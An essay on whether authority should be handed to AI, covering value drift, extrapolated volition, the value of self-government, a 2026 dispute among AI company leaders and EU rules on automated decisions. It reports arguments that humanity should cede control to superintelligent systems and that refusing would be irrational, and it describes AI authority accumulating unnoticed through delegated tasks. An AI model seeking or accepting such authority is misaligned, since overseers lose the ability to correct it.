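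Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, supports handover and accepts that values will drift, but denies that this is an objection. The argument is that over long periods values drift towards whatever spreads best, whoever is in charge. The only way to stop this is to lock in current values, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. If drift will happen anyway, it is no more an objection to AI control than to human control. On this view, it would be better to put AIs in charge that revise their values by careful moral reasoning than to let the values that spread best win out.

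This is partly right, because nobody grows up free of influence, and parents and advertisers don't ask permission either. But a child in an ordinary town hears from many people who disagree with one another, and can compare their views. A single system that sets the budget, runs the schools and answers everyone's questions would leave few competing sources to learn from. Several AIs from different makers might restore some of that variety, if they actually disagreed.

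### What people would want if they knew more

A more ambitious reply is that the AI should follow what people would want if they were better informed, rather than what they want now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, worked this out in detail in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B.

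*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies the same idea to everyone and to harder questions. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It then acts where their extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky distinguishes three problems with predicting people's wishes: *spread*, or how unpredictable a person's future wishes are; *muddle*, or how far they contradict each other; and *distance*, or how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. All three should make the AI much more reluctant to impose something than to prevent something.

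The proposal directly addresses value change. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid a future in which people spend eternity wishing the programmers had done something differently, so the AI is supposed to look ahead, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". In 1990, the AI would foresee that people who had lived with the traffic for thirty years would want trees, and it would plant them straight away.

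But someone has to define the extrapolation. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to succeed at hunting and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid. Very different lives lie between the two, and deciding which of them counts as growing up properly is itself a value judgment. Even the order of lessons may matter. Residents may decide to keep the pool if they hear how many children drown each year before they hear what it costs, but may decide otherwise if they hear the cost first. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. He was prepared to accept any of them as long as the result was a nice place to live.

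Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted future and approve or reject it before anyone switches the system on. But he also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If the judge's horror doesn't prove that the extrapolation has gone wrong, it is hard to see what could prove it to a person living today.

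Yudkowsky did not intend the first extrapolation to be final. It should ask people what system they want, including one that replaces it, leave options open where the future is unpredictable, and shut down safely if human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. He expected direct voting to replace it as people grew wiser. These are serious safeguards, but they mostly depend on what the AI predicts people want, rather than on what people actually ask for. Yudkowsky would not let one human treat another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. He makes an exception for AI because it could predict Fred so much better, but Fred has no way to check whether it does.

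The idea is still influential. In its guidance for Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good according to a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow a "basin of consensus" that would emerge from the growth and extrapolation of humanity's moral traditions. If there is no such basin, Claude should follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

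A decision can take future values into account without idealising anyone. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should combine what their past, present and future selves value into a weighted average. Suppose the harsh treatment would leave the cancer patient deaf. She now rates that life at 4 out of 10, but she would rate it at 8 once she had adapted. She rates life after the mild treatment at 5 and always would. If her present self has weight *w* and her later self has weight 1 − *w*, the harsh treatment scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 4*w*. This is higher than the mild treatment's 5 whenever *w* is less than three quarters.

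So the choice depends on the weight, which the arithmetic doesn't determine. The patient can reasonably set it herself, because both selves are hers and she can ask deaf people what their lives are like. But a town that weighs its present voters against their grandchildren is deciding for other people. Humanity as a whole would also have no one to ask, since no other society has been through a handover.

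### If later values are worse

Both of these replies assume that an AI ought to keep up with people's values in some form, which a supporter of handover may question. If the residents come to despise newcomers and want to bar them from the library, the newcomers are better off with an AI that sticks to the tolerant values of 1990.

How good this reply is depends on the kind of change. *Moral progress* is a change for the better, made for good reasons. For example, few residents in 1990 minded that wheelchair users could not get into the library, but by 2020 most thought it unfair. *Drift* is a change that is neither better nor worse, as when a town that loved brass bands comes to prefer football. *Corruption* is a change for the worse, such as the new hostility to newcomers, which might have grown out of years of false stories about crime. People in the middle of a change are bad at telling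 which kind it is, and the hostile residents probably believe that their views have improved.

If the argument is that AI should follow later values because they are better, it assumes that morals generally improve. Yudkowsky thinks humanity's morals have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and the abolition of slavery makes that plausible. But this doesn't guarantee that morals will improve in one town over the next thirty years, so the reply defeats this version of the argument.

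On another version of the argument, later people are entitled to live by their own values, whether or not these are improvements. This is close to Jefferson's view and requires only that values drift. The town wrongs nobody if it spends its music budget on a football pitch, and the residents lose something if an AI keeps paying for brass bands that no one goes to hear. But the entitlement does not extend to mistreating others, so the residents have no right to shut newcomers out of the library, however sincerely they want to.

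The more modest version that survives all three replies is that people should keep the ability to correct whatever governs them, because they cannot tell in advance whether the next change will be progress, drift or corruption. Suppose, pessimistically, that values do not tend to improve over time, and that each generation's values have an independent 50% chance of being badly wrong. A town that locks its AI into today's values has a 50% chance of ten bad generations in a row. If each generation can reset the AI, the expected number of bad generations is still five out of ten, but the chance that all ten are bad falls to 1 in 1,024.

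The town also gives up its even chance of ten good generations, so on these numbers correction is better only for someone who thinks a permanent error is worse than the same amount of error in shorter spells. That view is reasonable, because the victims of a passing error can hope to see it end. Drift strengthens the case for correction, because only a town that can reset its AI gets the football pitch. The argument doesn't require later values to be better, though it would be stronger if people learned even a little from their mistakes.

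Confidence that today's values are right and that later ones will be corrupt would defeat this case, but such confidence is hard to justify. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that any past society avoided oppressive discrimination, needless wars and torture, and adds that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid going badly wrong. Bentham's Bulldog takes this as a reason to hand over to AIs that reason about morality better than people do. It is also a reason to distrust the first instructions people give those AIs and people's judgment of which AIs reason well.

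A corrupted generation might use its power of correction to abolish that power. Constitutions guard against this by requiring delays and large majorities, and an AI that only protected elections would serve a similar purpose. It would preserve people's ability to change course without committing them to a particular one, but if nobody could dismiss the AI, the original problem would return.

Even Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to include a legal process for humans to take back control, something like a constitutional convention. Bentham's Bulldog nonetheless doubts that human control is the safer default, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Slavery did last for thousands of years, but people who keep power can still hand it over later, whereas people who have given it up must rely on the AI to return it. The remaining disagreement is whether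 the right to take back control should ever expire. Bentham's Bulldog asks for it only if the handover comes early, presumably because later AIs would have earned more trust. But people living under those AIs would still change their minds, so they would need the convention as much as earlier generations did.

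## The case that deciding for ourselves is valuable in itself

The argument from value change would have little force against an AI that followed people's values perfectly. Suppose the town has one. It plants trees in the year residents come to prefer them, never steers anyone's opinions, and never needs correcting. Some residents would still object that the town no longer governs itself. Since the results are as good as anyone could want, these residents must think that deciding is valuable in itself.

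### Two distinctions in goodness

"Valuable in itself" can mean two things, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996) separates. It can mean that something is valued as an end rather than as a means, or that it has its value in itself rather than from another source. Korsgaard calls a thing *intrinsically* good only in the second sense, and *extrinsically* good if its value comes from another source. So something can be an end and still owe its value to its circumstances. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not exchange it for a warmer plastic parka, yet nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold.

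Many philosophers use "intrinsic" more loosely, to mean valuable for its own sake, which is the sense that matters here. Deciding for oneself can have this value in some circumstances and none in others, so it can matter even if most decisions are not worth making ourselves. People lose little when a machine chooses the width of a drainpipe. The cancer patient's choice matters because the body and the remaining months are hers. Something of value would be lost if a stranger chose for her, even if the stranger reasoned in exactly the same way and picked the same treatment.

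In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) finds a gap in Korsgaard's scheme. A man may value his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. Some people may value council meetings in the same way. They don't enjoy the meetings or expect better roads from them, but value them as a sign that the residents are free citizens.

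Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that mink coats and similar examples cannot be valuable for their own sake, because their value always derives from the value of something else. If deciding is like the coat, it matters only because of some other good, such as living a free life. But something can derive its value in more than one way. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) separates things that are of ultimate concern from things that contribute value to something larger. Deciding may contribute to a self-directed life as a verse contributes to a song. If so, deciding is not a basic value, but the conclusion about AI would hardly change, because a life with no deciding in it would not be self-directed.

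### Goods that include the doing

A *constitutive good* is one that partly consists in doing the thing yourself. An article in The Conversation by a researcher on human-robot interaction describes an imaginary robotic assistant that offers to go on holiday in its owner's place. The robot can travel as cargo, needs only electricity, won't get lost and speaks all the local languages. Sending it would save the owner money, but the owner wouldn't have a holiday. Similarly, someone who takes a helicopter to the summit arrives sooner than a climber but hasn't climbed the mountain, and a man who sends an AI to dinner with an old friend hasn't had dinner with his friend, however well the AI talks.

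Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, have had to work out what they value about doing things themselves. *Mario-Dressed Speedrunner Breaks World Super Mario Bros. Record On Halloween Stream* (Kotzer, 2026) reports a record that came within two frames, or about a thirtieth of a second, of a perfect run. Software can already play such games with inhuman precision, but runs made with its help have a separate website. One of them, *styng's PC Sonic Mania "Encore Mode" in 27:23.417* (styng, 2026), lists 26,499 re-recordings, or returns to an earlier point in the game to try again. The *Pokémon Blue* record that Zhou's friend set by prompting Claude was also for a tool-assisted run, so it took nothing from people who play by hand.

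People who play by hand sometimes make the game harder on purpose. Huiberts (2026), in *Games Done Quick*, describes three months of preparation for a live run in which two people shared one controller to play *Hades II*, a single-player game. Sharing a controller would make no sense if the goal were to finish the game efficiently.

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) offers a theory of what such people want. On Bradford's account, an achievement is a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person must bring about through competence and not luck. An achievement can be valuable even if its product is worth nothing by itself, as with a finished speedrun, because much of the value lies in the exercise of will and reason. If this is right, an AI that makes a task effortless can remove the achievement even while improving the product.

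Bradford's account works well for games and much of art, but less well where other people need the product. A surgeon who turned down a better machine for the sake of a harder operation would achieve something, but her patient would get worse care. The account also doesn't imply that people should look for difficulty everywhere. Nobody would admire a councillor for making the budget harder to work out by refusing to use a calculator. The difference seems to be that climbers choose a summit for the sake of the climb, while a town needs a budget whether or not it is hard to produce. People can also find new difficulties when machines remove the old ones, as the makers of tool-assisted runs have. The value of achievement is therefore a reason to keep some difficult activities, but rarely any particular one.

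### Mill on choosing a life

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes a broader claim about a person's whole life. In its third chapter, Mill asks why people should not just follow custom, and his answers apply fairly well to following an AI. Custom may rest on experience that was too narrow or was misread, and it may suit most people but not a particular person. A good enough AI would avoid both problems because it could draw on far more experience than any tradition and fit its advice to one person. Mill's remaining objection is that even a good and suitable custom develops nothing in people who follow it only because it is the custom. He writes that judgment, discrimination and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and that, like muscles, they improve only with use.

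Part of Mill's argument is instrumental. If the worry is that unused minds get weak, people could exercise them on something else, as office workers go to the gym. But Mill also grants that someone might be guided along a good path without using their mental faculties, and asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He calls individuality one of the elements of well-being, which makes it part of a good life and not only a means to one. On this view, if an AI made all of someone's choices during the day, mental exercise in the evenings would not make up for the loss.

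Mill says that people use these qualities in proportion to how much of their conduct they settle by their own judgment, so his argument concerns the overall share they decide for themselves rather than any particular task. By this measure, a commuter who stops driving and spends the time working out whether to change career has lost nothing, while someone who lets an AI choose their career, flat, friends and evening film has lost a great deal, even if each choice seemed easy to give up. Comparing people with AI one task at a time can miss this kind of loss.

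Mill thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for "automatons in human form" that built houses, grew corn, fought battles, tried legal cases and said prayers. This is weaker evidence against automation than it looks, because he describes replacing people, not relieving them of work. A farmer who no longer has to hoe corn is still there. But the tasks on Mill's list differ in how much it matters that a person does them. Corn tastes the same whoever grew it, but it is doubtful that anyone has prayed if a machine says the prayers.

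Mill limits the principle to matters that do not primarily concern other people, so it covers the patient's choice of treatment much better than it covers a councillor's vote on other people's taxes.

### A machine that produces results

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an *experience machine* that can give people any experiences they like. Users float in a tank with electrodes in their brains, believe that everything is real, and come out briefly every two years to choose their experiences for the next two. Nozick expects people to refuse because they want to do things and not just feel as though they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. If refusing is reasonable, experiences are not all that matters.

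People may refuse the machine because they distrust it or, as surveys suggest, partly because they prefer the life they already have, so their refusal is not conclusive. The larger problem is that the thought experiment does not apply to most defenders of automation. An AI that runs a town produces real roads and a real pool, and someone can want those without thinking that only experience matters.

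Nozick's *result machine*, a less famous device from the same pages, is a closer analogy for AI. It produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. A town would get its roads, a novelist would get her novel, and nobody would be under any illusion. Nozick still thinks something would be missing, and finds it most disturbing that such machines would be "living our lives for us".

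This argument describes the worry about a very capable AI well, but gives anyone who does not already share it little reason to. It would also apply to a dishwasher, which is a small result machine, yet nobody thinks a dishwasher lives their life for them. The argument needs a way to tell which results belong to a person's life only if that person brings them about.

### When deciding matters more than deciding correctly

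Raz's theory of authority allows for this distinction. An AI passes his normal justification thesis if people would do better by following it, but it has authority over them only if it also meets what *The Service Conception*, an article on Raz's theory, calls the *independence condition*. This requires that conforming to the reasons that apply to a matter be better than deciding it for oneself without authority. An AI might choose a better husband for a woman than she would choose herself. Most people would say that she should still make the choice, and Raz's theory allows them to say so without denying that the AI is the better judge.

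Suppose an AI would choose the right treatment for 90 out of 100 cancer patients, while 70 of them would choose it for themselves. These are the same figures as for the engineer's bridges, where following the AI was plainly sensible. With the patients, we also have to consider whether 20 more correct choices are worth 100 people not choosing for themselves, a question nobody would think to ask about bridges.

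The condition does not specify which matters are exempt or how large a gain would change the answer. A supporter of handover can accept it for marriage but not for government, and an opponent can apply it to most of politics. So it allows that deciding can have intrinsic value, but doesn't establish which decisions have it. Still, even on the theory of authority most favourable to Alexander's comparison of the state to a service provider, defenders of the comparison have to show that governing is more like inspecting bridges than like choosing a husband.

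Some questions may also have no correct answer until somebody decides. A young woman who could be equally good and equally happy as a nurse or a carpenter may make one of them right for her by committing to it. Before then, even an AI that knew everything about her could not identify the right career, because there would not yet be one.

### Governing together

People decide a budget together, and a value found in private choices may not carry over to public ones. Richard Arneson, in "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), argues that democracy is a tool, to be judged entirely by its results. A vote is a share of power over other people, and on Arneson's view nobody has a basic right to that power. The retired swimmer who votes for the pool is also voting to make everyone else pay for it. If an AI governed with better results, the residents would lose nothing they had a right to. The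 argument is strong because it can leave the patient in full control of her treatment while denying that the council deserves the same protection.

The usual reply is that democratic procedure treats people as equals. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that because people disagree about the common good and tend to see it from their own position, giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all recognise. This is a good reason not to let the twelve cleverest residents run the town. It is a much weaker reason to keep out an AI, because no resident would have any say and so none would rank above another. Drawing one resident's proposal out of a hat would also treat them all equally, but hardly anyone would say that a town run that way governs itself.

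So the opponent of AI government has to value self-determination, and not only equality. The value of self-determination can't lie in each person's influence, because in a town of 10,000 voters one vote almost never changes anything, and a resident who loses it loses almost no control. A singer in a choir of 200 also has almost no influence on the sound, but she would still lose something if a recording replaced the choir. Real towns are less like choirs, because many residents never vote and those on the losing side live under rules they opposed. This makes self-determination in a town less valuable, but it doesn't show that it has no value.

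In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) doubts that Raz's view of authority as a service can explain where democratic authority comes from. If it cannot, that is a problem either for Raz's account or for the idea that democracy has authority of its own.

If two towns had identical budgets, one set by its residents and the other by an AI, and no other effects differed, Arneson would have to say that neither was better governed. Facts about roads would not settle the disagreement between Arneson and someone who thinks the first town has something the second lacks. But anyone who prefers the first town has to say how much worse its roads could get before they would move, and very few people would stay no matter how bad the roads got.

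### Two statements from 2026

Two essays from November 2026 make the case for deciding for ourselves in less academic terms. In one, Teslo recounts a conversation with someone building AI at one of the large companies. This person said they did not prefer permanent human disempowerment but could see no other outcome after superintelligence. Teslo struggles to see what democracy would mean in such a world, and thinks the promised utopia looks closer to a dystopia.

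Teslo also complains that hardly anyone has a satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another. Letting people keep working would not keep them useful. A doctor may go on seeing patients after an AI has become better at it, but she is useful only if they still need her, and she may by then be keeping them from better care. This loss would occur even in a society that never gave an AI any authority. It would not be total, since a patient's daughter would still want her own mother at her wedding, even if someone more accomplished could attend.

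Zhou writes "I do not consent", and does not want to outsource his own mind, or his society's, to a machine. He thinks the only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves, not one that claims to solve all their problems. This is close to the ideal of self-development that Mill took from Wilhelm von Humboldt. Zhou's example is writing. Over many years he has built a style distinctive enough that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 often identifies him as the author of his unpublished essays, and he is proud of it. He accepts that AI can make genuine art, but he minds hearing the same voice in videos, conference talks and emails from people who used to have their own.

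Zhou's further argument does not depend on intrinsic value. He thinks every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, so no single authority can satisfy all of them, and under a permanent peace some would always lose. A supporter of handover could try to answer this by designing a fairer AI, but no design would answer his point about writing, because he wants to write the essay himself even if somebody else could write a better one.

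### Choosing to let something else choose

Anyone who values autonomy seems obliged to respect people's choice to delegate. If a patient tells an AI to pick her treatment, that is her decision, and a hospital that forced her to choose the treatment herself would be overriding it. By this reasoning, automation never conflicts with autonomy as long as people agree to it.

Gerald Dworkin's essay "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982) supports the reply up to a point. Dworkin argues that more choice is often not better, because choosing takes time and information, and having an option makes people responsible for how they use it. A patient who can choose a milder treatment may have to justify her choice to a daughter who wants her to live longer, whereas she would owe nobody an explanation if the doctor decided. Dworkin thinks being recognized as someone capable of choosing matters for its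 own sake, but each additional choice does not add to that recognition. A woman who leaves her pension, her insurance and her route to work to an AI may be no less autonomous than before, and she has more time for the decisions she cares about.

But a choice made freely can still involve a loss. Robert Paul Wolff claims that accepting authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* argues that even if Raz's theory answers Wolff, it does so by letting one aspect of our autonomy give way to another. Similarly, the patient who follows the AI may be making an excellent trade, but she gets more of what she wants by doing less of the judging herself.

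Mill's discussion of slavery in the last chapter of *On Liberty* helps to show when handing over decisions stops being an exercise of autonomy. Mill generally wants the law to leave people's private choices alone, but he agrees with its refusal to recognise contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery. One reason to respect a voluntary choice is that it is evidence that the person finds what they chose at least bearable. A man who stays in a job he could leave keeps providing that evidence, but a slave's staying is not evidence because he cannot leave. By selling himself, he also gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide what to do with his life. Mill thought these reasons applied far more widely, but only within limits, because the necessities of life require people to accept some restrictions on their freedom.

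Residents who let an AI set the budget for a year and then renew the arrangement are like a man who stays in a job he could leave. If they hand over the budget for good, they are more like the man in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery, because their initial agreement is the only evidence there will ever be that the arrangement suits them. The comparison with slavery is imperfect, since people under a benevolent AI might keep nearly all their private freedoms and would not be anyone's property. But the handover is harder to justify in one respect, because the man gives away only his own liberty, while a majority that votes for a permanent handover also gives away the liberty of its opponents and of children not yet born.

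The reply that choosing to delegate is itself an exercise of autonomy works when people delegate their own affairs, can take them back, and still have enough left to decide. It does not work for constitutive goods, which people can have only by taking part themselves. Someone who freely sends a robot on holiday in their place has exercised autonomy but has not had a holiday.

### Ten tasks

The table sorts ten tasks by what is at stake when a person does them. "Mixed" means that the result matters and so does who decides or does the work.

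| Task | Kind of good | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a town's tax receipts | Instrumental | The council needs an accurate figure, and its origin makes no difference. |
| Reading hospital scans for tumours | Instrumental | What patients need is an early and correct diagnosis. |
| Driving to work | Instrumental | Most commuters only want to arrive. |
| Choosing a cancer treatment | Mixed | Survival and pain matter a great deal, but the body and the time are the patient's. |
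| Setting a town's budget | Mixed | Residents need good services and may also value governing themselves. |
| Sentencing an offender | Mixed | Consistency matters, and so may the fact that fellow citizens are passing judgment and can answer for it. |
| Writing an essay | Mixed | Readers may want only the information, but the writer may be working out a view or a style. |
| Going on holiday | Constitutive | The good consists in being there. |
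| Climbing a mountain | Constitutive | Reaching the top by other means is not a climb. |
| Apologising to a friend | Constitutive | The friend wants the person who did the wrong to own up to it. |

An AI should take over forecasting, reading scans and most driving if it is shown to do them better, at an acceptable cost and without making anything else worse. A forecaster may be sorry to stop, but the town has no duty to let anyone keep making forecasts that are worse than the AI's.

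The value of deciding for ourselves is one consideration among others when the decision concerns a medical treatment, a budget, a criminal sentence or an essay. A small improvement in survival may not justify taking the choice from a patient who wants to make it, but a large one may persuade her to give it up. Two people who agree on every fact about the AI's performance can still reasonably disagree about whether to let it decide, if one of them cares more about making the decision personally.

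It is often unclear what it would mean for an AI to take a holiday, climb a mountain or apologize better than a person. An AI can word an apology more gracefully than most people can, but if the offender has no part in it, the friend they hurt has not received an apology. The comparison does make sense for parts of these activities, and an AI may well be better at booking the hotel, predicting the weather on the mountain or pointing out excuses in the apology.

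People will dispute some of these placements. Driving means more to a rally driver than to most people, and an employee who has to file a weekly report may care no more about writing it than about forecasting tax receipts. The most important dispute is over the budget. On Arneson's view, it would move up beside the tax forecast, since only the results would count. Zhou might move it down towards the apology, arguing that a society no longer directs itself if a machine decides its direction, however well things go. Anyone who leaves it in the middle accepts that better roads can justify some loss of self-government, and must then say how much.

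## The case for delegating tasks but keeping authority

A town may hope to have both better roads and self-government. It could let an AI do nearly all the work on its budget, and even make many of the decisions, while residents keep the final say over what the budget is for. On this view, people keep the power to set the AI's aims, review what it does, and take the job back.

Each of these powers is of little use without the others. If a council sets the AI's aims but never looks at the accounts, it will not know whether the AI is pursuing those aims. If it reads the accounts but cannot dismiss the AI, it can only complain. If it can dismiss the AI but lets it choose the aims, it can judge the AI only by the AI's own standards.

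This position combines parts of all the others. On this view, nobody should do a job badly just to go on doing it. The residents can give the AI new aims if their values change, and they still decide the larger questions, which matters if governing themselves is part of what they value. The drawback is that people with the final say will sometimes make bad decisions.

A supporter of handover can object that the council's power to overrule the AI is useless if the council never uses it, and loses some of the efficiency gain if it does. But a power that is never used is still worth having in case it is needed. Overruling a forecast does lose some efficiency. It is much less clear that efficiency is lost when the council decides that swimming matters more than smooth roads, since the AI is no better at judging what the town ought to care about.

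### The dispute of November 2026

Nearly everyone who spoke in the public dispute among AI companies in November 2026 claimed to want people to stay in charge, but they disagreed about who meant it. Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), published on 18 November and adapted from an October lecture at Harvard, gives Ball's own views, not OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball said in the lecture that researchers largely agree that AI will become better suited than people to running companies and governing bodies. Ball rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy" and doubts that it is inevitable. Someone who thought it inevitable five or ten years ago, and had heard what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

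That is decent evidence that people overestimated the speed of the change, but weaker evidence about where the change ends, as Ball admits. If autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, Ball said, many of liberalism's foundations may have to be abandoned. Ball (2026) is firmer about the goal in an earlier post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which holds that human institutions should keep primacy in directing world affairs, and that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if that means some loss of security and growth.

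Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that offering people a cure for cancer in return for losing all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That remark is about what the public will accept, but Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" in itself. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang also finds it hard to imagine people controlling an AI that improves itself without restraint, according to a Chinese account of the dispute, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026).

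Three days later, the Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. This is the argument that whoever does a thing better should do it, and it rests on the unstated premise that only results matter. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

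Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks:

- His remark about turning life-critical cases over to AI dates from February 2026, and he added that society would need time to adapt.
- That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them.
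- A 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Their criteria might derive from human values.

Amodei answered on X the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination. As Castro recounts, he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished such rule from letting AI complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would still slow or stop such automation in some cases, such as when it threatens severe job disruption or when AI helps to build the next generation of AI without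 adequate human supervision.

The reply largely accepts that only results matter in driving and drug design, but denies this for government. The position it states is the one described at the start of this section. But it does not mention the earlier remarks, and some of them fit the distinction between tasks and authority better than others. Driving is plainly a task. An AI that leads a research project has some authority over the people on it, but the university can replace it, so this is delegation. An autonomous weapon carries out a task that includes deciding whom to kill. The imagined economy is the hardest to fit, because what a society rewards is close to what the society is for, and an AI that decided this by its own judgment would be governing. However, Amodei presented this economy as one possibility, which does not amount to recommending it.

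Williams does not believe the denial and argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams adds that handoverism is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation and has much influence at the company. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 presentation, disclosed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide had full corporate approval.

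Mowshowitz has the better case about what Amodei has said he wants. Amodei has repeatedly stated his view, and the opinions of colleagues and the leanings of a movement are weak evidence that he holds a different one. They are still some evidence, because a chief executive has good reason to deny a view that, as Williams points out, the public strongly dislikes. The Axios report and the denial can both be accurate, because the report is largely about employees.

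A company can erode human authority even if its chief executive sincerely opposes that, so Amodei's sincerity matters less than it may seem. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies have no better plan than handing control to AI. They talk about doing something democratic and hope that people, helped by wiser AIs, will work it out. Mowshowitz also discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal for keeping people in control by using AI to monitor AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak expects this to fail on the present course.

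Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei made a similar complaint about competitors, calling their positioning "vibes-based". He argued that they say AI should be just a tool but sell products that automate as much as anyone's. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed. If the charge is fair, the public can learn little about what any company's products will do, including Anthropic's, from the company's stated view on handover.

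A separate criticism concerns who set the aims. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that building machines to replace people is incompatible with a truly democratic approach, since no one voted for it. Governments regulated cars after they were introduced without a vote, and cars did not reduce voters' ability to regulate. If AI might reduce that ability, it is more important to ask voters early.

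### What European law requires

The European Union has put parts of this position into law. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision, such as refusing a loan, has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

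The article restricts automated decisions, not automated tasks. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank may have a computer do every calculation as long as a person decides. The meaning of "solely" matters because a clerk who approves every refusal in two seconds has hardly decided anything. European data protection regulators have advised that the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's computed score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

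Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and the courts. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act became law in August 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

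Both articles protect people when a machine assesses them, but neither specifies who should set the machine's aims. A budget is not a decision about an identifiable person, and the AI Act does not list budgeting among its high-risk uses, so a council could let an AI write the whole budget without breaching either article. Local government law probably fills part of this gap, because it commonly requires the elected council itself to adopt the budget, but councillors can still vote for a budget they have not read.

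### When tasks add up to authority

A council might gradually give an AI authority over its budget without ever voting to do so. In the first year, the AI only forecasts tax receipts. The forecasts are good, so the council asks it to draft the budget, and later to prepare three versions and recommend one. After choosing the recommended version six years running, the council stops asking for the others, though it still adopts the budget every spring. Even when there were three versions, the AI chose which three. If all of them closed the pool, the council had no option to keep it open.

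Limited time also makes authority hard to exercise. If the AI proposes 600 transfers between departments each month, and the finance committee meets for five hours, the committee has 30 seconds for each transfer. It can reject any of them, but it cannot work out in that time which ones it should reject.

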